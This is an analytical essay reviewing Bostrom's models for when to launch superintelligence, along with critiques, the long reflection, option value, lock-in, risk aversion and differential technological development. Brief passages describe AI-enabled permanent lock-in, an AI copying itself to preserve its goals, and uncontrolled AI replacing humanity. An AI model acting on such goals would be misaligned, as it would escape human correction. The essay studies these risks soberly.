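| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year | Starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year | Starts at 50 per cent and falls by a hundredth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
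| Discount later years by 3 per cent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Extra years of life have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference. At 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted ones, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. In a choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the tolerable risk from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Someone who cares even moderately less about the distant years of their own life should therefore accept much less risk than 97 per cent.

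If life after the launch would be twice as good, the same limit rises from 44 to 72 per cent. A higher discount rate can then shorten the best wait, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. For a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent cuts the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

No matter how good life would be after the launch, some risks are too high to accept, because waiting makes people more likely to reach that life. At a 3 per cent discount rate, with the risk falling by a tenth a year, nobody should launch while the risk is above 34 per cent.

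The last row allows for people who value an extra ten years much more when they expect to live 30 years than when they expect to live 1,390. Bostrom measures this with a parameter, γ, like the one economists use for consumption, and takes a fairly mild value of 0.26 from health research. Someone with that γ would refuse a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining life, but would take the gamble if the chance of death were below 40 per cent.

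Many people are surely more cautious. Someone with a γ of 0.8 would accept at most a 13 per cent chance of death to double their remaining life. Even that person should tolerate a 51 per cent risk in the original choice between now and never, without discounting, because a successful launch multiplies their remaining life by 35. More caution lowers Bostrom's limit a great deal but leaves it far above what most people would accept from a new technology.

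### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom next separates the time it takes to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between having it and deploying it widely. He does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it in their work, and to slow later as they run out of easy problems.

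In all eight of Bostrom's examples, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available and by 25 per cent a year for the next year. It then falls for five years, by 5 per cent a year in half the examples and 10 per cent in the others, and after that by 2 per cent a year in all of them. In one case, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year both until it arrives and during the later five-year period. The best pause after AGI arrives is then 9.4 months if launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50 per cent risk.

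Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could make AGI arrive sooner. In the same example, with an initial risk of 20 or 50 per cent, they should develop it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which would let them launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise could have. With an initial risk of 80 per cent, they should not speed up development at all, and should pause for 2.2 years after AGI arrives.

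Bostrom sums up his recommendation as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully.

These pause lengths depend largely on the timetable he assumes. The best pause in his tables is very often exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes safety progress slows. His general advice to pause while safety work is most productive is sensible. But nobody has measured how quickly that work will go, so the figures give little guidance on how long a real pause should last.

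Other changes could alter the best length for the pause. If a medical breakthrough before the launch stopped people from ageing, they could wait longer, and the 1.3-year pause in the example with a 50 per cent risk would become 6.3 years. If early AGI instead helped people make weapons and the death rate doubled, the 9.4-month pause would shrink to 3.6 months. Bostrom thinks mortality at that stage is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, because new medicines take years to test and distribute.

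In his most elaborate model, nobody knows how dangerous the AI is, but people can test it. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 per cent of the time. Under the best policy, people launch sooner if the AI keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the example where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another example, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk at launch from 15 to 17 per cent. As with quasi-option value, the tests have value only if people would act on the results.

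### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that nobody controls the timing of AGI, and he lists many ways a pause could do more harm than good. People might pause too early, achieve little and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. If companies kept improving chips and algorithms during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a powerful authority that later became oppressive.

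A short pause might become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. It could happen even if nobody is inconsistent, as long as the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Each group would prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group would have its own reasons for delay.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up some or all of its lead on extra precautions. That pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but would be more likely to become bureaucratic or military. An international ban could stop countries from racing each other, but a ban strict enough to work would stop AI from advancing anywhere and would be more likely to become permanent.

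These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them are, and hurrying is also dangerous. His advice depends on developers being able to pause at the end. If they race and reach that point within months of one another, each may be afraid to stop. He acknowledges that a leader is less able to pause when competition is intense, and that the leading developers were only a few months apart when he wrote the paper.

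### The old, the sick and the poor

The average person in these models has 40 years left to live, but some people have much less. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's basic formula, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to delay the launch by almost 13 years, and someone who expects to live another 10 by only about four months. People with miserable lives also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

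Many moral views give priority to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this generally favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people tend to benefit most from it. He says people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait, even though their populations are younger.

It is less clear whether old people are worse off in the relevant sense, because they have already had more life than the young. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment. The treatment would let either of them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because they have lived less so far.

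Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, on which living well past about 70 adds little to a person's life. This view would significantly delay the best launch date, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose the years they would normally expect. He replies that people may undervalue extra years because they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's lives to prolong their own.

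### The same launch, judged for humanity

From an impersonal point of view, ordinary deaths matter much less to when superintelligence should be launched, because new people are born and humanity continues. The main danger of waiting is that another existential catastrophe happens first. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that compares this state risk with the transition risk of launching superintelligence.

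Let δ be the yearly risk of existential catastrophe before the launch, and let p(t) be the risk of the launch itself. If a successful launch makes humanity safe, its chance of survival is

S(t) = e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t)).

Binder's rule is to wait as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than δ, the yearly background risk. If the launch risk falls at a constant proportional rate r, then under this rule people should launch when that risk reaches δ / (δ + r).

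If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the launch should wait until its risk falls to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.94 per cent, which takes 29 years. Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 8.1 months for the same AI and safety research. The table compares both goals, using his figures for individual mortality.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Average remaining life expectancy of people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
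|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 per cent | 1,120 years | 80 per cent |
| 8 months | 19 per cent | 1,121 years | 81 per cent |
| 5 years | 12 per cent | 1,094 years | 88 per cent |
| 11 years | 6 per cent | 1,006 years | 93 per cent |
| 29 years | 1 per cent | 692 years | 96 per cent |
| 50 years | 0.1 per cent | 429 years | 95 per cent |

Almost all of the disagreement comes from the danger of waiting. An individual faces a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent, 25 times the assumed existential risk. If the yearly existential risk were 2.5 per cent, Binder's rule would also imply launching within about five months.

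The table also shows that people now alive gain little from choosing exactly the best date for themselves. Waiting eight months adds less than a year to their life expectancy, compared with launching at once. Waiting five years would shorten their life expectancy by about 2 per cent but reduce the launch risk from 19 to 12 per cent.

A forum reader made a similar point by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. They would then wait about 11 years, and in none of the cases in Bostrom's basic table would they launch within four years. This is a serious weakness in the case for hurrying, since it shows that people need not be anywhere near impartial between themselves and future generations to prefer a substantial delay. (The delay does no good if safety research is making no progress.)

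The impersonal answer is also uncertain, because it depends on the background risk. The best wait falls from 29 years to about 8 if that risk is 1 per cent a year, and rises to about 51 if it is 0.01 per cent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI risk is high compared with all other existential risk, and tends to increase it otherwise. It notes that war could make AI more dangerous, while methods of improving human thinking could make it safer.

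The disagreement also remains if there is a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. Suppose AGI already exists, launching it would carry a 20 per cent risk, and safety work follows Bostrom's timetable with the 5 per cent rate. Bostrom recommends a pause of 1.3 years. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, Binder's rule gives a pause of about 33 years, because even the slow progress at the end reduces the launch risk by more than the background risk that waiting adds.

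Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed is consistent with Binder's rule. He thought then that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and in the table a 29-year wait reduces it by 16 points. He does not retract that argument in his new paper. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis, but left it for future work that he says may never be done. He also says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

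### Consent and concern for descendants

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient normally decides whether to have an operation, but a few people could launch superintelligence and put everybody at risk. Häggström thinks it is reasonable to require the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though he does not ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban.

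Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint on the forum, saying that the analysis leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help them make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström, because people who refuse this gamble, unlike patients who refuse an operation, may have to go through with it anyway.

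Consent matters more if the benefits are unequal. Bostrom considers how people's needs differ, but assumes that a successful launch lengthens everybody's life. One forum critic asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got the extra 1,360 years. The world's average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the tolerable risk would be about 0.001 per cent. The tolerable risk would be 25 per cent if one person in a hundred benefited and 77 per cent if one in ten did, though nine people in ten would then be risking their lives for no benefit. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals may gain more than others, but does not examine this in the paper.

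Another reader noticed a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that would die. His simplest model, like Jones's, therefore treats a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing half of humanity, provided the survivors get their 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he meant the 97 per cent figure to show only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. The figure leaves out distribution, among other things.

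Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Häggström says he cares about future generations and that this concern falls outside Bostrom's analysis. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he suggests that its effects roughly cancel out, since an old person might want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren and a young person might want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents.

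That may be true for relatives who are alive together. But the wish for humanity to continue has no such counterpart, because a faster launch cannot help people who have already died. Bostrom told Kulveit that wanting the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. Yet living people have that wish, so an account of what they want should give it some weight.

Bostrom told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, only that it could be one part of a more plausible moral view. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that earlier generations who followed Bostrom's reasoning would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

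A commenter who shared Bostrom's doubts cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said that caring less is very different from not caring at all. He is right, and the forum reader's calculation suggests that even modest concern for them would change the best launch date by years.

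Häggström calls Bostrom's remark about leaving the impersonal view for later "a kind of deniability clause", since readers may take the paper as advice to hurry. Bostrom did state his assumption openly in the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared in its February post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). But he is not always as careful elsewhere. In the paper on his website, he writes that once one considers both sides it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise individual life expectancy, while in the forum version it "becomes plausible". The second wording is better, because the claim still depends on nearly everyone getting a much longer life.

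Bostrom's case also depends on people now alive having no other way to live much longer. Several forum critics complained that he does not estimate the chance that medicine will slow ageing without superintelligence, or that people could have their brains preserved until doctors can revive them. He agreed that progress on either would be a good reason to wait longer, though he noted that very few people choose preservation and that research on ageing has been slow. If people now in middle age had a good chance of reaching effective treatments anyway, they would have much less reason to accept a risky launch.

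## Whether survivors would use their options well

In Bostrom's 2026 models, a launch of superintelligence is successful if people survive it and then enjoy long, healthy lives. Its value for the far future also depends on what the survivors would do next. A civilization that can settle the galaxy could fill it with good lives or miserable ones, and nobody knows which it would be.

A common answer is that this uncertainty is a reason to survive, because extinction is irreversible, while survivors can learn more before deciding how to go on. Suppose that extinction and staying at home are both worth 0, and that settling space is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. If people had to settle space before finding out which, survival would be worth 0 on average. If they could find out first, and stay at home when settlement would be bad, survival would be worth 50 on average.

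### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period for working out how humanity could use its options well. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes it as a stable state in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. They would put off irreversible projects, such as settling other stars, until afterwards. According to the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*, Ord suggests it should last centuries or more, and MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years.

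These periods are short compared with the future they could improve. Ten thousand years is a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future, so reflecting for that long would be worth the delay if it made the future just over 0.001 per cent better. The danger of waiting matters much more. To keep the total existential risk over ten thousand years to 1 per cent, humanity would need to keep the annual risk to about one in a million, a thousandth of the 0.1 per cent that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for the present. MacAskill and Ord therefore place the reflection after humanity has made itself safe, which assumes that the time of perils will end.

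In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests keeping a variety of cultures and letting people move fairly freely between them, because where they move would be some evidence of which societies are better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that a long pause could make people worse at thinking. War and commerce punish groups that misunderstand the world. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or because believers shunned everyone else. If the economy also stopped growing, people could gain only what others lost, which would give them a reason to use moral arguments as weapons. Migration might also mislead people about which societies are better. A slightly happier society with no children could get all its migrants from a society with many, and it would look better even though it could not exist alone.

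This is a good argument against stopping economic growth, but the essay admits that MacAskill does not clearly propose that. It suggests that people reflect while they settle the galaxy, which would give up much of the benefit of reflection because settlers who left with mistaken values might be impossible to call back.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one form of "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares reaching it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where they want to go. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes wealth, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win, though humanity could survive without most of these.

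### Who would be in control

Survival was worth 50 in the example only because people could always stop a bad future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that people usually could not. To decide against settling space on moral grounds, people would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to leave. People with all three would probably settle space fairly well anyway. The worst futures mostly arise under indifferent or malicious rulers, who would make worse decisions than people today would.

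In the example, survival is worth 50 × s, where s is the chance that people would stop a bad future. Suppose half of all surviving civilizations are wise enough to stop one. If wisdom were unrelated to whether a civilization was heading for a good or bad future, s would be 0.5 and survival would be worth 25. But if nine-tenths of the wise civilizations were heading for good futures anyway, people would stop only one bad future in ten, and survival would be worth 5.

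Brauner and Grosse-Holz get a similarly modest result from their own model. They put the option value at 0.07 when the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. If the possible values followed a bell curve centred on zero, the option value would be about 0.22 for people who never made a mistake.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* asks why a dystopia would be so dystopian if the people in it could reflect carefully and agree to end it. The essay quotes Lukas Gloor, who expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return rather than from plans people adopt after years of thought. One reader added that reflection is little comfort if the wrong agents are doing it, since machines that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips might first reflect at length on what color to make them.

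The objection is strong, but choosing later still has some value. Gloor himself says option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even thoughtful people could cause great harm by mistake, and they might discover considerations nobody has thought of yet.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also measure only the option of not settling space. People in a middling future might never consider giving up space settlement but could still abolish factory farming or free an oppressed class. The figure of 0.07 leaves out the value of all such reforms.

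### Whether survival is good on average

Despite their doubts about option value, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk is good on most views that judge actions by their results. They expect future people to want either what people today would want after careful thought or things people today would find neutral. They think future people are much less likely to want exactly what people today would hate. Most harm would then be a side effect, as in factory farming, which people developed because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer.

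Side effects can still be enormous. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine present-day civilization spreading into space with its animals, whether that future is good overall depends on how much small animals count. Their model gives it a positive value if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative value if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then outweigh happy people. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a person's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a person under the first method and a hundredth as much under the second. They have little confidence in the model's assumptions, and changing those could reverse the result again.

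Human extinction also might not leave the universe empty. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, or aliens or an uncontrolled AI could take the space that humanity would have settled. Suppose that humanity's future is worth −10 and a replacement's −20. Extinction is then an improvement only if the chance of a replacement is below 50 per cent. The possibility of a replacement should make pessimists about humanity less willing to see it disappear.

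None of this will persuade someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. A civilization spread over many stars would probably contain some people in agony, even if nearly everyone else flourished. So on at least one reasonable moral view, survival could be bad even if most survivors chose well. But an attempt to hasten extinction could fail and leave a more violent world, so people who hold this view have better reason to work on preventing the worst futures. People who want humanity to survive can support that work too.

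### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, compares work on survival with work on K, the value of the future if humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Their formula adds the effect of an action on the chance of survival (its existential impact) to its effect on K (its trajectory impact). In their example, a strong world government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the future 5 per cent worse, a net loss of 4 per cent. The government would break even if it removed a 5 per cent risk and produce a net gain if it removed a larger one.

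Under Maxipok, only the existential impact counts. That would be reasonable if almost every possible future were either near-best or near-worthless whatever people did, because K would then hardly change. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it after considering three ways to defend it.

**Convergence.** Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. Growing wealth might be one cause, because people get less and less out of spending more on themselves, while someone who wants to do good can always do more. Suppose a person gets 1,000 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves and y units from spending y on moral goals. They will spend the first 1,000 on themselves and the rest on moral goals. They would therefore spend half of a fortune of 2,000 on moral goals, and 99.9 per cent of a fortune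 of a million.

Moral goals can be mistaken, and MacAskill and Assadi imagine people building endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish wishes are also limitless, such as the wish to live as long as possible. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being convinced. A reader of Forethought's forum summary replied that people who want to do whatever is truly best should come to agree as they share information. That is plausible, but the reader acknowledged that no amount of information would unite someone who only wants to help chickens with someone who only wants to help cows.

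If there is a limit to how good a future can be, and a happy society of a hundred billion people would already be close to it, then many futures would be near-best. For this argument to work, the limit must fall within a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilizations to reach but high enough that the present world is far below it.

Badness does not seem to have a matching limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if the value of good futures is capped at about what one solar system could hold, and the badness of hells is not capped, then a chance of the worst outcome greater than one in 10²² would make survival bad on average. People who relied on this defence of maxipok could end up recommending extinction. A reader of the summary doubted that the future would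 contain vast numbers of lives worse than death, because people could choose to die. That assumes they would be free to do so, and prisoners and farmed animals generally are not.

**The best things may be far better than the rest.** One way of using resources might produce over a thousand times as much value as the others that people are likely to choose. If so, only futures devoted to that use would be worth much. The evidence from human experience is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi are undecided. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But ten years at the happiest level of one's life does not seem worse than a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience.

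Even if the best things are that much better, different groups might divide up space. If the groups that used their resources in the best way held 30 per cent, the future would have about 30 per cent of its possible value. Another reader of Forethought's summary objected that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good and only survival would matter. But people can still change the average, even if it is easy to predict. If 10,000 independent groups each had a 10 per cent chance of using an equal share well, the share used well would almost always be between 9 and 11 per cent. Raising each group's chance to 12 per cent would make the future about a fifth better.

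A weaker version of Dichotomy is harder to dismiss. One reader suggested that most permanent changes that lead away from the best futures would destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value. Those changes would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would usually be a good choice even if some futures had intermediate value. The rule also has a practical advantage, because rival countries could agree not to destroy the world much more easily than they could agree on whose values should shape it.

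### Lock-in

Work on the quality of the future matters little in the long run if its effects fade, and they may, since empires fall and values change. MacAskill and Assadi argue that extinction is not the only lasting change possible this century, because there could also be lock-in, an event that makes values, institutions or a distribution of power effectively permanent. They think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction.

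They describe two ways lock-in could happen. A government could use advanced AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Human officials die and change their minds, but an AI could keep copies of itself in many places and check its goals against the original ones. Lock-in could also come from settling space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first groups to claim them might keep them forever. Shorter-lived events could lead to either result. For example, a dictator might gain ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and then get the AI needed to rule permanently.

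A reader of Forethought's summary thought that such an AI might drift anyway, because new evidence could change its beliefs and the meaning of the concepts used to state its goals. Drift matters because it could make the world government's harm temporary. If the harm lasted 100,000 years of a billion-year future, a 5 per cent loss during that time would reduce the whole future's value by only 0.0005 per cent, far less than the expected loss from a 1 per cent extinction risk. The government would do more harm than good only if its damage had at least a one in five chance of being permanent.

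Lock-in is also the main reason people cannot simply survive first and improve things later. People who survive under a permanent regime have lost most of their options.

### When a better future is worth some extinction risk

The formula also applies if the world government already exists and people are considering abolishing it. They would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction in return for a future about 5.3 per cent better, for an overall gain of 0.04. Abolishing the government would be worthwhile at any risk below 5 per cent.

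K is an average over everything survivors might do, so their judgment affects how much risk a capability can justify. Suppose survivors have a 10 per cent chance of using their options well and getting a future worth 100, and otherwise get a future worth 1. K is then 10.9. The table shows the effect of three possible changes.

| Change | New K | Largest tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|
| The best future becomes twice as good | 20.9 | 48 per cent |
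| The best future becomes twice as good, but people are half as likely to reach it | 10.95 | 0.5 per cent |
| People become slightly wiser, and their chance of choosing well rises to 12 per cent | 12.88 | 15 per cent |

A capability that makes the best future twice as good may justify almost no risk if it also makes people much worse at choosing among their options, while a small improvement in their judgment can justify far more risk.

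The formula does not support taking a risk when people could get the same improvement safely. In the bioterrorism case, they might find a way to detect dangerous microbes without an authoritarian government. The formula also gives little practical help if nobody knows how to raise K. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against focusing on better futures, since it is much less clear how to bring them about than how to make survival more likely. A definite increase in extinction risk is hard to justify when the improvement may never come.

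### Aversion to risk

These comparisons all use expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that people may rationally give bad outcomes more weight than that. Suppose a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally must choose between a nature reserve that offers 49 new species for certain and one that offers an even chance of 100 or none. The second has the higher average, at 50, but it seems rational to choose the first.

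Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which the weight of an outcome is

r(chance of doing at least that well) − r(chance of doing better).

If r(x) = x, this weight is the outcome's probability. Pettigrew's main example uses x^1.5, which gives more weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value the even chance of seeing 100 species at about 35 species.

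When extinction is the worst possible outcome, such caution makes people less willing to take risks. A capability that doubles the value of the future would justify a risk of only 37 per cent, instead of 50. Abolishing the world government would justify a risk of 3.4 per cent, instead of 5.

But survival could turn out worse than extinction, and that possibility can reverse the effect of caution. Pettigrew considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. In the long futures, humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time.

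| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99 per cent | About 98.5 per cent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 per cent | About 1.5 per cent |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

By expected value, a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 does as much good as a billion extremely happy years. A cautious person, however, gives the miserable future almost five times the weight of the happy one, even though it is a hundred times less likely. Survival could lead to either future, so this person should prefer a charity that works for a painless end to humanity. With these figures, the preference switches from preventing extinction to bringing it about once the exponent in r is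 above about 1.4.

Pettigrew shows that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it depends heavily on the happy future being so unlikely. If the happy future had a 10 per cent chance and the miserable one 0.1 per cent, the ratio between them would be the same, but the happy future would have about 21 times the weight of the miserable one. The cautious person would then want humanity to survive, and the miserable future would need a chance of about 3 per cent to reverse that preference. Someone who is fairly hopeful about humanity can therefore be quite cautious without wanting it to end.

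Pettigrew also argues that people who do not mind risk should choose cautiously when they choose for others. He imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to go on. A fall would badly injure them all. Five would want to continue and three to turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest the simpler explanation that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

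They add that it may be impossible to defer to future people, because present choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a woman can have a cautious child now, who will have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or she can wait and have a different child, who will love risk and will certainly have a merely satisfactory life. Caution favours the certain outcome and love of risk favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have had the other.

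Their most useful reply is that someone who fears a long miserable future can work directly against permanent tyranny or factory farming. It is always better to replace a miserable future with a good one than with extinction. Since people will not all agree to stop having children, anyone trying to hasten extinction would probably have to use something like war or engineered disease, which could leave survivors in the misery that extinction was meant to prevent. Pettigrew does not recommend extinction, and says he does not know what conclusion to draw.

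His theory also creates a problem for the argument that survival keeps options open. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilizations have a 70 per cent chance of both becoming utopias and a 30 per cent chance of both becoming dystopias. The people on one planet are so cautious that they would rather end both civilizations than take this gamble. They can end their own now, or wait for a 50 per cent chance of being able to end the other as well.

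If a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and r(x) is x², ending their own civilization now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might give them exactly what they want. Waiting scores lower because the chance of ending both adds a middling outcome, which cuts the weight of the utopia from 49 to about 12 per cent but that of the dystopia only from 51 to about 28. These people would therefore turn down a free chance to prevent a gamble they consider unacceptable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether that is reason enough to abandon the theory.

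## Choosing which capabilities to develop first

People may be able to avoid some of the risk of a new capability by developing protection against it first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

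He did not want to rely on bans, because he thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential. A ban that some people break may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm. But a single violation could be fatal if it released a destructive machine that could copy itself in the wild.

Bostrom later conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability as long as research continues. This seems to leave little to choose, but he replied in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it also matters when a capability "is developed, by whom, and in what context". *Differential technology development* (Wen, 2024) quotes this passage.

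In his most ambitious example, from 2002, he argued that humanity should develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. His reasoning was that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and a superintelligence could help them build defences against destructive nanomachines sooner, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Suppose superintelligence brings a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe whenever it arrives. Suppose also that nanotechnology brings a 10 per cent risk if it comes first, but only 1 per cent if a superintelligence is there to help. The total risk is then 28 per cent with nanotechnology first and about 21 per cent with superintelligence first. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. If it raised the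 risk from nanotechnology to 30 per cent, the total risk with superintelligence first would be 44 per cent.

### Two inventions in two orders

In a simpler example, a weapon creates an existential risk of 1 per cent a year until there is a defence against it, and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. Nothing else threatens humanity, and the danger ends in year 100. If the weapon arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 30, the cumulative risk is 20 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.001 = 0.27, which means about a 24 per cent chance of catastrophe.

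| What happens | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years with the weapon but no defence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon first | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 | 24 per cent |
| Defence first | Year 30 | Year 10 | 0 | 7 per cent |
| Weapon first, but ten years later | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 16 per cent |
| Weapon first, but defence ten years sooner | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 16 per cent |
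| Weapon first, and both ten years sooner | Now | Year 20 | 20 | 24 per cent |

Changing the order of the two inventions removes more than two-thirds of the risk, even though both still exist by year 30 in every row.

The order of development can also change whether a capability is worth having. Suppose the research that leads to the weapon also makes the future 10 per cent better. By the break-even test, that benefit justifies a risk of up to about 9 per cent. The research is therefore worth doing only if the defence comes first.

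The order matters less when the defence is poor. If the defence only halved the danger from the weapon, the chance of catastrophe would be 42 per cent with the weapon first and 30 per cent with the defence first.

A defence also has to be in use, which can happen long after its invention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that the operators of power grids and similar systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or even decades, often because the systems cannot stop running. A repair protects these systems only from the date the operators install it.

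### Safety, defence and substitution

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's proposal into advice for governments, companies and research funders. They argue that people should consider how technologies affect one another, as well as judging each one separately. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that can reduce it:

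- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, as when engineers fit nuclear weapons with locks that need a code.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and protect people from it, as vaccines do.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Substitutes are particularly attractive because, if one is as useful as the risky technology, people can have the better future without the added danger.

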